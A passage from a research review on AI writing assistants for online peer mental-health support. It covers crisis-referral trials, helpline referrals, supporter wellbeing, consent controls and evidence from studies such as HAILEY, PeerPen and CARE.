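All the policies except plain withdrawal rely on crisis referral, which helps only if people follow it up. Koko, a peer support app, ran the trial closest to this setting. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, followed 1,580 users whose posts the app had classified as a possible crisis. When the classification was uncertain, three moderators independently reviewed the post, taking 77 seconds on average.

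Koko had assigned users at random to one of two versions of the app when they joined. Both versions showed people who might be in crisis a list of services suited to their country and problem. One version then added the question, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Users who answered that they weren't likely to could choose reasons from a menu and read a response of two or three sentences to each.

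Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. Among the rest, 53.1% only wanted to chat and 42.5% feared someone would call the police. Smaller groups felt their thoughts were too intense to share (30.7%), distrusted professionals (19.7%) or had no phone (13.7%).

The app sent a follow-up survey several hours later. Among respondents, 48.9% of the group with the extra step reported using a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others.

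This result is impressive for a few sentences of automated text, but it relies on self-reports. Only 41.3% of people answered the survey, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. If we assume that no one who didn't answer used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. Morris also co-founded Koko.

The trial also can't show which part of the step worked. Users who explored more of the menu were no more likely to seek help, so being asked the question may have mattered more than reading the answers.

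A Dutch trial modelled on the Koko trial measured clicks instead. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken a self-test on the helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and had little interest in contacting the helpline. Half read a message tailored to their reason for holding back, and half read general advice. A direct link to the helpline was used by 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. People who read the tailored message did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later.

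Both Dutch groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor, whereas Koko's comparison group was not asked. That fits the idea that the question itself accounts for much of the effect, but a simpler explanation is that people overreport seeking help. The link may also have helped. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test visit the page about contacting the helpline, while about a third of those who finished the trial used the link when they had to choose between "helpline" and "exit". People who complete a study may be unusually willing, but putting the link directly in front of someone has no downside.

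The least encouraging result comes from *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* by Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), a group that includes two of the Koko researchers. They followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Their tool sent 221 prompts to 36 people who had reported some intent to kill themselves. People opened and answered 87% of the prompts, but in the surveys an hour later nobody reported having used a crisis service. They usually said that it wouldn't help or that they had handled things alone. Those who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average.

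These participants had long histories of suicidal thoughts and saw the same messages repeatedly, as regular members of r/SuicideWatch might. A referral may help someone who has never heard of a helpline, but someone who has called three times and felt worse needs a different suggestion. The trials don't cover referral by a peer, who can ask about a person's experience with helplines before offering a number.

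### What a good referral contains

A referral has to be local to be useful. Both 988 and 911 are American numbers, so an assistant that adds them to every reply will mislead many people on an international forum. If the writer's location is unclear, as it often is, the assistant can suggest that the supporter ask, or offer a directory of helplines by country. It should copy the details from a list that the community checks regularly, since models can invent helplines.

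The seeker also needs to know how to make contact. When ResourceBot asked people whether they preferred services they could text or call, they chose text 81 times and call 19 times. A parent with sleeping children may not be able to talk aloud, and someone in danger from a partner may not be safe doing so. A good referral gives the opening hours, the cost and a way to make contact without speaking, if there is one.

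It helps to address the most likely objections to calling before the person raises them. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not calling was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." A supporter can say that people don't have to be about to die to call. Someone who just wants to chat may prefer a text service, and the supporter can also offer to keep talking in the thread.

An assistant should answer honestly when someone fears that calling a helpline will bring the police. Koko told its users that fewer than 1% of calls to lifelines lead to emergency visits. That may reassure some people, but the figure covered particular services in 2017, and an assistant shouldn't repeat it about another country's helpline. It also shouldn't promise that the police will never come. Goel and colleagues' protocol is slightly inconsistent on this, since it forbids promises of confidentiality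 but has the model describe 988 as confidential. It would be better to link to the helpline's own explanation of when it contacts emergency services. If the seeker still decides against calling, the supporter can ask who else they would trust.

A referral to the parent might read, "If you're in the US, you can text 988 now without waking the kids. It's free, and you don't have to be sure it's an emergency. Their website explains when they'd involve anyone else. I'd like to hear how it goes, if you feel like telling me." If the parent may be in immediate danger, the assistant should give the emergency number first, and the rest can wait.

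Reaching a helpline doesn't guarantee further care. In one American study covered by *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers that a lifeline referred went on to use mental health care. Some of the others may come back to the forum, which is another reason for the supporter to leave the conversation open.

### The supporter afterwards

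None of these studies measured what happened to the person who replied. A peer supporter may have been suicidal themselves, and a post like the parent's can bring those feelings back. They may also refresh the thread all night and never learn what happened. If an assistant helps them write the reply but offers no support afterward, they are left to deal with this alone.

The platform can easily give the supporter some help. Before they reply, it can tell them that they don't have to, and that passing the post to a moderator counts as helping. Afterwards, it can confirm that a moderator has taken over, without revealing anything private about the seeker. It can also let the supporter mute the thread, offer them someone on the moderation team to talk to, and give them the same local helplines it gives seekers.

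The platform should be careful about how it praises supporters. Telling a supporter "You may have saved a life" implies that they would have been to blame if the person had died. It is kinder and more accurate to tell them that they answered someone in pain and that what happens next doesn't depend on them alone. A moderator should say this rather than the assistant, particularly if the seeker has stopped replying.

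## How can writing help be offered without intruding?

Most posts involve no crisis, but an assistant can still get in the way of a good reply. It intrudes on the supporter if it interrupts their thinking, gives them more to read or makes them sound like someone else. It can also intrude on the seeker by analysing their post, labelling it or redirecting them to a service when the seeker hasn't asked for this. A feature that helps one of them may intrude on the other. For example, a tag reading "severe distress" might save the supporter a minute but make the seeker feel treated as a case.

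### Scores or examples

*Exploring the Effects of Technological Writing Assistance for Support Providers* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of MepsBot, a prototype that predates today's language models. One version scored a draft for informational support (such as advice) and emotional support, then suggested one improvement. The other showed highly scored comments from r/depression that resembled the draft. Both versions offered help only after the writer clicked "Preview", so everyone wrote a first draft undisturbed.

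Thirty students with symptoms of at least moderate depression each replied to three posts. Half used each version, which gave 45 replies per group.

| | Scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replies changed after the help appeared | 16 | 36 |
| Sentences changed | 39 | 74 |
| Changed sentences that involved advice | 5 | 24 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

Across both groups, confidence that the reply gave emotional support rose from 4.3 to 5.1 out of 7, and satisfaction with the reply rose from 4.8 to 5.6. No comparison group only paused and reread their draft, so the pause may account for some of the gain. Praise may also have contributed, because the software gave 42 of the 45 first drafts in the scoring group its top mark for informational support, although it had sorted comments correctly only about two-thirds of the time in testing. Several people saw a high score and posted their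 reply unchanged.

Examples led to more rewriting and more advice. Eleven of the 15 people who saw the examples worried that they might be misleading, since they came from ordinary members. One participant said the examples had taught them how to encourage someone "to try a therapy". An assistant that shows examples therefore needs the same checks for clinical advice as one that writes drafts.

### Should help arrive unasked?

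MepsBot offered help only when the user clicked for it, whereas the tool that Sim and colleagues tested in Singapore offered help throughout a live chat. After each message from the simulated client, the tool displayed three suggestions: an open question, an empathetic response, and some reassurance or information. Graphs beside the chat tracked the client's emotions, including how positive and how agitated the client seemed.

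Twelve trained supporters chatted for about half an hour each. Nine used the AI's suggestions, and the average adoption rate was 29.1%, though one person reached 70%. Supporters lightly edited suggestions in 21 cases, blended several in nine and used them directly in six. One supporter found some suggestions better than what they would have typed, but others found them generic or said they didn't fit what the client had written.

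Three supporters complained that suggestions often came too late, sometimes after they had replied. Late suggestions only give supporters more to read while someone is waiting for help. Half the supporters made little or no use of the emotion graphs, and some said constantly watching them added pressure. One called the graphs "stressful", though potentially helpful.

A tool could instead offer help when the writer seems stuck. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing assistant that prepares suggestions after a short break in typing and announces them with a discreet notice. Two small studies with a total of 21 people gave early evidence that it helped writers express themselves and explore ideas, but also revealed tensions over timing and control.

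A peer supporter may pause on purpose rather than because they are stuck. One supporter in Singapore held back after the client gave a vague answer, explaining, "I didn't want to probe again". Showing this supporter three new questions would not have helped.

It is also hard to predict when people want writing help, even by asking them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices between pairs of writing situations. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no bearing on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what people said they wanted were right 57.7% of the time, and predictions based on their behaviour were right 61.3% of the time. An assistant this inaccurate would interrupt many people who didn't want help.

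A button that stays in one place is therefore a better default, at least on a forum, where nobody has to reply within a minute. In a live chat, the button also has to work fast. A few MepsBot users got stuck halfway through a comment, and one participant thought the bot could ask whether they would like a tip. That question would still interrupt supporters, so they should be able to turn it off.

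### What professionals made of the suggestions

Sim and colleagues then showed recordings of the Singapore chats to six professionals: four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker. On average, they rated the suggestions 4.1 out of 7 for fit with the principles of peer support or psychological first aid, a basic approach to helping people in distress. They liked having the suggestions sorted by type, but found them repetitive and thought some offered solutions before acknowledging how the client felt.

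The professionals also criticized the supporters, who often gave advice before they understood the problem and sometimes missed signs of distress. In one chat, the client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these", which could have been a sign of risk. The professionals thought it was a serious failing to move towards solutions at such a moment without first asking more.

It is unclear whether more suggestions would have helped. The professionals tended to find chats more natural when supporters had used more suggestions, but those with more suggestions also fit psychological first aid slightly less well. Twelve chats are too few to confirm either pattern. The professionals were also applying counselling standards, and Sim and colleagues point out that practical advice may be an accepted way of showing care in Singapore, where people often express distress indirectly. A real client might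 have judged the replies differently from both groups.

The professionals' proposals would mainly give supporters less to read. They wanted the tool to offer empathetic responses first and solutions later. They also suggested letting supporters control when suggestions appear and choose between several wordings of one kind of response, instead of comparing three kinds under pressure. They considered adapting a suggestion to the conversation a skill, so a button that inserts a whole message with one click may encourage supporters to send suggestions without adapting them.

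### Writing first or editing a draft

Kim and colleagues gave PeerPen two buttons inside a comment box that looks like Reddit's. "Generate" drafts a whole reply. "Improve" suggests separate additions to the text already in the box and replacements for parts of it.

Fifteen people tried PeerPen in hour-long video interviews, each replying to four or five real posts. They had to try both buttons at first and could then work as they liked. They rated each reply after submitting it, for a total of 17 drafted replies and 54 revised ones.

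| Average rating, out of 5 | Drafted | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Empathy | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Connection | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Actionability | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Safety | 4.82 | 4.74 |
| Keeps the content of the original reply | – | 4.33 |
| Keeps its tone and style | – | 4.22 |

The scores are high, but participants were rating replies they had just chosen to post. The two columns also can't be read as a comparison of AI-first and human-first writing, because participants could use "Improve" on an AI draft and many combined the two functions. Only actionability differs much between the columns, and a more actionable reply is not always better in peer support. Ratings for keeping the original content and style varied most, and only some people still recognised their own voice after revision.

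In interviews, participants felt a reply was theirs when they had written something first and then chosen which changes to accept. One described the work as an even split with the AI but still preferred to write first. Two others felt they had mostly been tidying up the AI's work, and one of them thought it would be better to write something and let PeerPen clean it up. A participant who found the drafts didn't match their voice said the tool saved no effort.

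But some people can't write the first draft themselves. One participant was afraid of saying the wrong thing and valued the draft as a "launch pad". Several participants who normally only read posts said PeerPen would make them more willing to reply. Removing drafts would protect the voices of people who already write, but it would take help away from those who would stay silent without it.

Kim and colleagues suggest giving the least help that will get someone started. Someone who can't begin might get an outline, and someone who knows what they mean but can't phrase it might get a few example phrases. A full draft would still be available on request. Two participants also wanted to tell PeerPen what they were trying to say before it wrote anything. A supporter replying to the person who eats lunch in their car might decide to share a similar experience of their own and type "I did this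 too, it took me ages to go in", which the assistant could help turn into a reply.

Even small suggestions made on request can weaken a writer's sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write three texts in varying order: an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with an assistant that offered one sentence at a time when asked. Participants rated their ownership of the assisted texts 0.85 to 1 point lower on a 7-point scale, though they found the work easier. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since a cover letter tends to sound less personal than an email.

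Matching the suggestions to a sample of the person's writing restored about 0.43 points. For a member of a mental health community, the obvious sample is their old posts, some of which may describe very painful times. The assistant should use these posts only if the member agrees, and should let the member provide a different sample.

### Local changes, with reasons

PeerPen's "Improve" button shows the supporter's words struck through in red and the proposed words in green. Participants liked being able to accept or ignore each change separately. However, some suggestions were long or repetitive, and five people couldn't tell where an addition would go in their reply. Four wanted the tool to highlight the passage that each suggestion would change. That request seems sound, as *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to the relevant passage improves writers' sense of control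 and ownership. One participant wanted to select the passage that needed help, so that the tool would leave the rest unchanged.

PeerPen didn't explain its changes, so if it replaced "Don't feel stupid!" with "It doesn't sound stupid to me", the supporter had to guess why. A short note could explain that the first version tells the person how to feel. The supporter could then disagree, or use the same idea in a later reply without help.

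Reasons for a suggestion also take time to read, so they should appear only when the supporter asks for them. Reasons may also make a poor suggestion more persuasive. Kim and colleagues cite research in which writers who understood an AI assistant better didn't necessarily get better at overseeing its suggestions.

### Authorship spillover

Some PeerPen participants worried that if everyone knew such a tool was available, readers would start to doubt all replies, including those people had written without AI. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover. One participant imagined seekers wondering whether anyone had read their post.

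Better drafts wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because a careful, well-written reply from a person would look more like an assistant's work. Participants also expected replies across a community to start sounding alike, which would give readers more reason to be suspicious.

Similarly, one professional in the Singapore study found a supporter's messages so scripted that they wondered whether the supporter was an AI planted to test them. The same professional had criticised this supporter for ignoring better suggestions from the tool. Knowing that AI was involved in the chats probably made the professional more suspicious, but members of a community with a built-in assistant would know that too.

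The PeerPen interviews can't show how common such doubts would be. Participants were making predictions, including about how seekers would feel, after an hour with a prototype. The sample probably understates opposition, because several communities refused to let the researchers recruit there and some individuals who disliked the idea declined to take part. Even so, five of the 15 participants were uncomfortable with using AI to answer suicidal or emotionally heavy posts. More than half the sample mainly read posts, so the interviews reveal little about how regular supporters would feel if their own replies came under suspicion.

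### Keeping a record of what the AI wrote

A platform could reduce some of this uncertainty by recording how the AI contributed to each reply. Kim and colleagues suggest distinguishing between replies that the AI generated, revised or only lightly assisted, instead of using a single "AI-generated" label, which would treat a supporter who accepted one phrase the same as one who posted an unedited draft. Recording whether the supporter or the AI wrote first would also be useful, because this mattered a lot to participants.

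Such a record may be useful even if only the supporter sees it. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes an earlier writing tool that tracked where each piece of text came from. Seeing these origins strengthened writers' sense of ownership because it made them think about what the AI had contributed.

Deciding whether to show the record to seekers is harder, since a label may make a kind reply seem less sincere. The record also covers only the built-in assistant, so the platform will have no trace of a reply pasted in from a general chatbot. It can therefore say that a supporter didn't use its assistant, but not that a person wrote every word.

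### Who can switch the assistant off?

Supporters should be able to hide the writing-help button, not just ignore it, and to hide any scores or graphs as well. This is the easiest control to provide, but it doesn't help the person seeking support.

Kim and colleagues propose that seekers be able to state whether they want replies written with AI help, much as they can already choose who sees a post. PeerPen doesn't have this setting, so its effects are unknown. When someone posts, one version would ask, "Can people use our AI tool to help them reply to you?" The answers could be "yes", "only to improve what they've written", or "no". If the seeker chose "no", the tool's buttons would disappear from that post and supporters would see a short note explaining why. Nothing would enforce the note, but most people who want to help would probably respect it.

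The default matters because someone in distress may not think about settings. If the assistant is on unless the seeker objects, many seekers will get AI-assisted replies without really choosing to. If it is off unless they agree, fewer people may reply, and the seeker won't know that the setting was the reason. Asking everyone avoids both problems but adds a question at a bad moment. A community could ask once, when a member joins, and let them change the answer for any post.

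The community also needs control over the assistant. Kim and colleagues point out that one member's willingness to use AI doesn't mean the others have agreed to let it help write replies in their community. They suggest that moderators and members decide together whether to allow full drafts, revision only or neither, and whether to restrict the assistant on high-risk posts.

### Help for the person who is posting

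AI can also help the seeker write the post. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey of 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Their most common reason for using AI was that they didn't want to burden other people, although most were already in clinical care. Help with wording a post might encourage some of them to approach people as well, though the survey didn't test this.

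Shin, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of AI-assisted Emotional Support Processes*, tested writing help with ten people in South Korea. As participants wrote a post, an app suggested one of six emotions and up to three keywords, all of which they could change. These became tags that other members could use to find posts. For replies, the app offered opening phrases from a counsellor, then prompted people to interpret the situation and ask a question.

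Participants in this small test said that the suggestions helped them understand their feelings and write more concretely. However, a counsellor who read the posts without knowing which ones had involved AI found the AI-assisted posts no more likely than the others to draw an empathetic response. The same counsellor did rate replies written with the app's help higher for empathy, at 4.55 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the others. Two participants found the reply prompts burdensome.

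One participant felt the app might be making an unintended "diagnosis" of their emotions, which left less room to work them out alone. The same person also said the app helped them see that they were only pretending to be stable. Another participant wrote more cautiously because other members would read the tags. The emotion model was correct on about 71% of its own test data, so some of the labels would have been wrong.

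A less intrusive tool could ask questions instead of naming emotions. For the person eating lunch in their car, it might ask "Do you want advice, or mostly someone to listen?" The answer would help supporters without any analysis of the writer's mood. If the tool suggests tags, they should stay private until the writer chooses to publish them. *MentalImager* (2024) explores another approach, using AI-generated images to help people express what they find hard to put into words.

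### Private offers in place of flags

Software may pick up signs of distress that the seeker hasn't asked anyone to look for. The British charity Samaritans once ran an app called Radar that scanned tweets for signs that someone might be struggling. People signed up to monitor accounts they followed, and Radar emailed them when it flagged a tweet, with guidance on offering support.

At the launch, Samaritans stressed that alerts went only to the subscriber's email address and never to their followers. This protected the subscriber's privacy but not that of the person who wrote the tweet, whom nobody had told or asked. People in Twitter's mental health community objected, and some feared that users would censor themselves. Samaritans suspended Radar within days and closed it permanently in March 2015, as Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reported.

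The tweets Radar scanned were public, as are posts on many forums, but people may still object to software that picks them out as vulnerable. A peer community can avoid much of this problem by showing the offer of help only to the seeker. After someone posts, a message might ask them, "Would you like to see some places where you can talk to someone tonight?" They could open the list, dismiss the message or turn off such messages. The post would carry no mark, and other members would reply to it as they would to any other.

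If a post suggests immediate danger, the platform may need to alert a moderator without asking the member first. Members should know this before they post. The rules can explain in a sentence or two what the software looks for, who sees an alert and what that person may do next.

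## Does AI assistance make peer support better?

AI assistance could improve peer support in four ways. Readers might rate the replies more highly, and supporters might feel more confident or learn to write better replies without the tool. Most importantly, the people seeking support might feel or fare better. One improvement doesn't guarantee another, and a supporter can grow more confident while getting worse at replying. Most research covers the first three.

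### The HAILEY trial

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested HAILEY with 300 TalkLife members. They randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Everyone first read a short lesson on empathy, then replied to ten old TalkLife posts.

People in the first group saw a prompt above the text box, "Would you like some help with your response?" If they clicked it, HAILEY suggested additions or replacements for their text. In one example, a supporter answered a post about an increasingly stressful job with "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggested replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter could accept either change with a click, edit it, ask for other suggestions or ignore them all.

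The researchers used two measures of expressed empathy, meaning the empathy visible in the text. Fifty other TalkLife members compared pairs of replies to the same post and picked the more empathetic one. An AI classifier also scored each reply from 0 to 6, based on whether the writer reacted with feeling ("I feel sorry for you"), showed understanding ("This must be terrifying") and asked further questions ("Are you feeling alone right now?").

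| | With HAILEY | Without HAILEY |
|---|---|---|
| Judged more empathetic by TalkLife members | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| Classifier score, all supporters | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| Classifier score, supporters who found replying hard | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| Classifier score, other supporters | 1.79 | 1.60 |

The members judged the remaining 15.7% of pairs equal. The overall score rose by 19.6%, or only 0.29 points on a six-point scale.

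Among the 91 people who found replying hard, the score was 38.9% higher with HAILEY, compared with 11.9% higher among the others. However, the researchers asked about difficulty after the task, so HAILEY may have affected who reported it. Experience is a more reliable way to divide the participants, because they described theirs before they started. Among the 95 who had never given online peer support, HAILEY raised the score by 33.7%, compared with 12.5% among the rest, so it probably helps beginners most.

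Other parts of the study may have improved replies more than HAILEY did. The original TalkLife replies to these posts averaged 1.11, while the group without HAILEY averaged 1.48. That gap is larger than the one between the groups with and without HAILEY, and it could come from the empathy lesson, the instruction to write an empathetic reply or the kind of member who volunteers for such a study. A community considering an assistant should therefore try a short lesson too.

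### Did supporters rely on HAILEY too much?

Sharma and colleagues could sort 116 of the 139 HAILEY users by how often they asked for help. About 16% asked on every post, 56% often, 6% once and 22% never. Only three people both asked every time and always used the suggestions. This is reassuring, since the instructions had strongly recommended checking the suggestions every time. But the study took participants only about 20 minutes on average, and someone who answers posts every night for a year may come to depend on the tool more.

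People who had access to the AI tool HAILEY but never consulted it wrote the least empathetic replies, averaging 1.13. The researchers suggest that consulting it could have helped them. However, people without access averaged 1.48, so not using AI can't fully explain the low score. Those who ignored the tool may have put less effort into the task.

HAILEY may also have reduced fatigue. Between the first five replies and the last five, empathy scores fell by 26% without it and 5% with it. Afterwards, 70% of HAILEY users said they felt more confident about giving support. They had also just taken a lesson and written ten replies, which may explain some of the increase. The researchers did not test whether these people later wrote better replies without HAILEY.

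### Why no seeker received the replies

To protect TalkLife's users, the researchers ran the trial outside the platform and told participants that nobody would post their replies. The posts dated from 2012 to 2020, so some support seekers had asked for help years earlier. The researchers also thought that asking seekers to rate the empathy of replies would be difficult and ethically risky.

This caution was reasonable for an untested tool, but it means nobody knows how recipients would have reacted to the replies. The person with the stressful job might have felt understood, or might have found "Have you tried talking to your boss?" patronising. They might have written back, or felt differently if they learned that software had suggested the question.

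The trial also excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, using a filter that matched words and phrases. The researchers applied the same filter to HAILEY's suggestions and recommended passing such posts to therapists. Participants flagged 1.6% of posts and 2.9% of suggestions as unsafe or inappropriate. Six of these cases needed closer attention, including a post whose writer had disguised self-harm content with unusual spelling and a suggestion that contained a term related to self-harm.

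Sharma and colleagues described the trial as non-clinical and did not study long-term clinical outcomes. The safety measures they list cover self-harm, offensive text and personal data, but not diagnosis or treatment advice. One example to follow in the empathy lesson was the reply from their earlier work on PARTNER that contains a guess at mania.

The paper argues that AI is safer when a human can reject its suggestions, which is plausible. It also concludes that such systems can improve replies "without increasing the risk of harmful responses". The trial can't support the claim about harm, because the raters compared the replies for empathy rather than harm, and no one seeking support read them.

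### Do supporters learn from practice with AI?

An AI assistant may improve a supporter's replies without teaching the supporter anything. To find out whether the supporter has learned, researchers have to remove the assistant and test how well the supporter replies alone.

In their 2023 study of CARE, a practice system with ready-made replies, Hsu and colleagues had fifteen 7 Cups volunteers each chat twice with a researcher playing a seeker, once with CARE and once without. When suggestions were visible, volunteers clicked on one before 75 of their 199 messages and sent 45 of those suggestions unchanged. Eight of the 15 said CARE increased their confidence, and eight said it disrupted their thinking. One said that without CARE they had to "work a little harder", which may mean it was doing some of the work for them rather than teaching them to do it.

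Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested a different system, also called CARE. They recruited 94 novices in the United States and Britain with less than a year's experience of counselling or similar work. Most had some education in psychology, social work, nursing or counselling. Each had a ten-minute chat with a simulated client, practised for 20 minutes with a second, then had a final ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, half could see AI feedback on messages they had already sent. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses and offered an alternative wording.

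Classifiers trained on experts' judgements then labelled messages in the first and last chats for four features. The table shows how the share of messages containing each one changed, in percentage points.

| Type of message | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shows empathy well | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Reflects the client's words or feelings well | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Asks a good question | +2.4 | +6.6 |
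| Makes a poor suggestion | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Empathy fell significantly in the group that only practised, and the 15-point difference in empathy between the groups is too large to put down to chance. The other differences between the groups could be due to chance, so although the feedback group improved significantly at reflections and questions, the trial can't show that the feedback was the reason.

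The simulated clients may explain why practice alone reduced empathy. They were designed to resist advice, so novices in both groups learned to give less of it. But the clients responded much the same way whether or not a message was empathetic, so novices gained nothing by showing empathy. The third client also disclosed less emotion, which may have led novices to ask for information instead. A practice tool without feedback could therefore teach supporters that empathy doesn't help.

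The group that only practised also gained confidence in its listening skills, by 0.36 points on a 0-to-7 scale. If the study had measured only confidence, practice alone would have looked successful.

The AI's feedback can also be discouraging. One participant, who received criticism on six of seven messages, felt that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Another, who had worked with people who misuse drugs, objected that the system kept recommending empathy in a case where they would have called child protection services. The session lasted 75 minutes and avoided the topic of suicide, so it can't show whether the skills last or carry over to real people seeking help in a crisis.

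### A larger trial of coaching

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran a similar experiment with 968 American adults. Each had three four-minute chats with a simulated person facing a problem such as a job loss or a relative's cancer. Between chats, some people got written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos of a human coach, some got both and the rest got neither.

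Another AI model scored six behaviours, including validating feelings and giving unwanted advice. The AI coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations compared with no coaching, the videos raised it by 0.55, and the two together raised it by 1.26. (A standard deviation measures how much scores usually vary between people.) A community that can't afford an AI coach could still get more than half the benefit from the videos, which last 92 seconds in total. The videos also reduced advice-giving about as much as the AI coach did.

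Only about 22% of people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those with no coaching. Coached people didn't write more. They also weren't just copying the coach, since they used one of its full example phrases in only 1.3% of conversations.

However, they were poor judges of their own replies. In 87% of self-ratings, people said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the AI judge agreed in only 9% of cases. Self-ratings barely correlated with the judge's scores. This is further evidence that confidence is a poor measure of skill, provided the AI judge's scores reflect the quality of the replies.

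### Do higher empathy scores mean better support?

There is some reason to think that more empathetic replies help seekers. Sharma and colleagues note that empathy scores from their classifier correlate with "likes" from seekers and with new relationships between seekers and supporters. In psychotherapy, patients whose therapists are more empathetic tend to do better. However, these are correlations, and therapists are trained and see their patients repeatedly. A more empathetic sentence from a stranger may have a much smaller effect.

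The HAILEY trial shows how the score can mislead. The researchers gave 30 extra participants the classifier's scores for their replies instead of suggested sentences. These participants' replies averaged 2.24, compared with 1.77 for people who used HAILEY's suggestions. Yet TalkLife members preferred the replies written with suggestions, by 47.8% to 37.9%. People who could see the score seem to have learned to raise it without making their replies more empathetic to readers. HAILEY has a related advantage because its model was trained to increase the same kind of score the researchers used to evaluate it.

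Suppose two people answer the post about eating lunch in the car. One writes "I'm so sorry. That must be so lonely. How are you feeling today?" This reply has all three things the classifier detects, but it would fit under many other posts. The other writes "I did this for three months. I finally went in because it was someone's birthday and there was cake." This reply would probably score lower, though the person who posted may be more likely to remember it.

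Human raters avoid some of these problems, but they are still reading about someone else's trouble. They also like AI writing. Replies that HAILEY's underlying model wrote alone did about as well with TalkLife members (48.2%) as replies that people wrote with its help (46.9%), so these ratings alone would give little reason to keep the human supporter. However, raters thought a person had written only 36% of the AI's replies, compared with 65% of the assisted replies and 70% of those written without AI. A seeker who came to hear from another person might care more about who wrote the reply than about its wording.

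Length and polish can also raise ratings. HAILEY often adds sentences, and Hsu and colleagues found that the typical message grew from 61 characters to 77 when volunteers could see CARE's suggestions. A rater may prefer the longer reply because it seems to have taken more effort. The same effect may have contributed to the good ratings that Kim and colleagues report for LLUMI and PeerPen.

Length isn't the whole explanation, though, because scores in the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues rose while word counts stayed about the same. In a follow-up, 150 people compared pairs of these conversations and tended to choose the higher-scoring one, especially when the gap was large. The researchers estimate that an outside reader would prefer a coached person's later conversations about two-thirds of the time. This is good evidence that coaching improves how replies read, but it isn't evidence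 that anyone felt better, since the simulated partners had no distress to relieve.

### Trials on live services

In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues randomly assigned 48 counsellors at the Dutch suicide helpline 113 to handle real conversations with or without an AI assistant. On request, the tool found similar moments in past chats that help-seekers had rated well, and showed what the counsellor had said next. Counsellors couldn't copy and paste the text, which encouraged them to use their own words.

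After each shift, counsellors rated how well they had handled difficult situations. The average was 7.5 out of 10 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Counsellors also often consulted the tool too late, after they had already replied. When they used it at a suitable moment, it offered something usable in 53 of 64 cases.

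The helpline already asks people to rate their chats, and the researchers used those ratings to choose examples for the tool. They did not report whether ratings improved when counsellors used it, which would have been much more direct evidence of whether the tool makes support better.

A much larger deployment began in March 2025 on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that drafts whole messages for counsellors to edit, send or discard. Of 56 counsellors surveyed, 98% found it helpful, 79% felt less stressed and 70% thought it improved their skills. All of them had used it for at least a month, so the survey left out anyone who stopped using it sooner. Most had postgraduate degrees in psychology, unlike typical peer supporters.

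We can learn more from the counsellors' edits than from the survey. Among 27,778 drafts that they changed substantially, they removed a question from 55% and an expression of empathy from 34%, and added empathy to only 7.5%. If a classifier rewards questions and sympathetic phrases, these deliberate edits would often have lowered the score. Researchers who watched counsellors at work saw some of them remove or soften early questions to build rapport and let the client lead.

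Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same helpline in which AI assistance improved counselling on 23 measures of quality, but their own study did not measure what happened to clients. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) did not measure this either. It describes itself as a field evaluation, but trained students played the clients. The researchers gave 34 professional counsellors in Germany a set of AI summaries and suggestions, and mainly measured which features they opened.

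| Study | How others rated the replies | Supporters' confidence | Skill without the tool | Outcomes for real seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hsu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Louie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Self-ratings of each chat | Yes | No |
| Salmi and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pham and colleagues | No | Views on stress and skill | No | No |
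| Steigerwald and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

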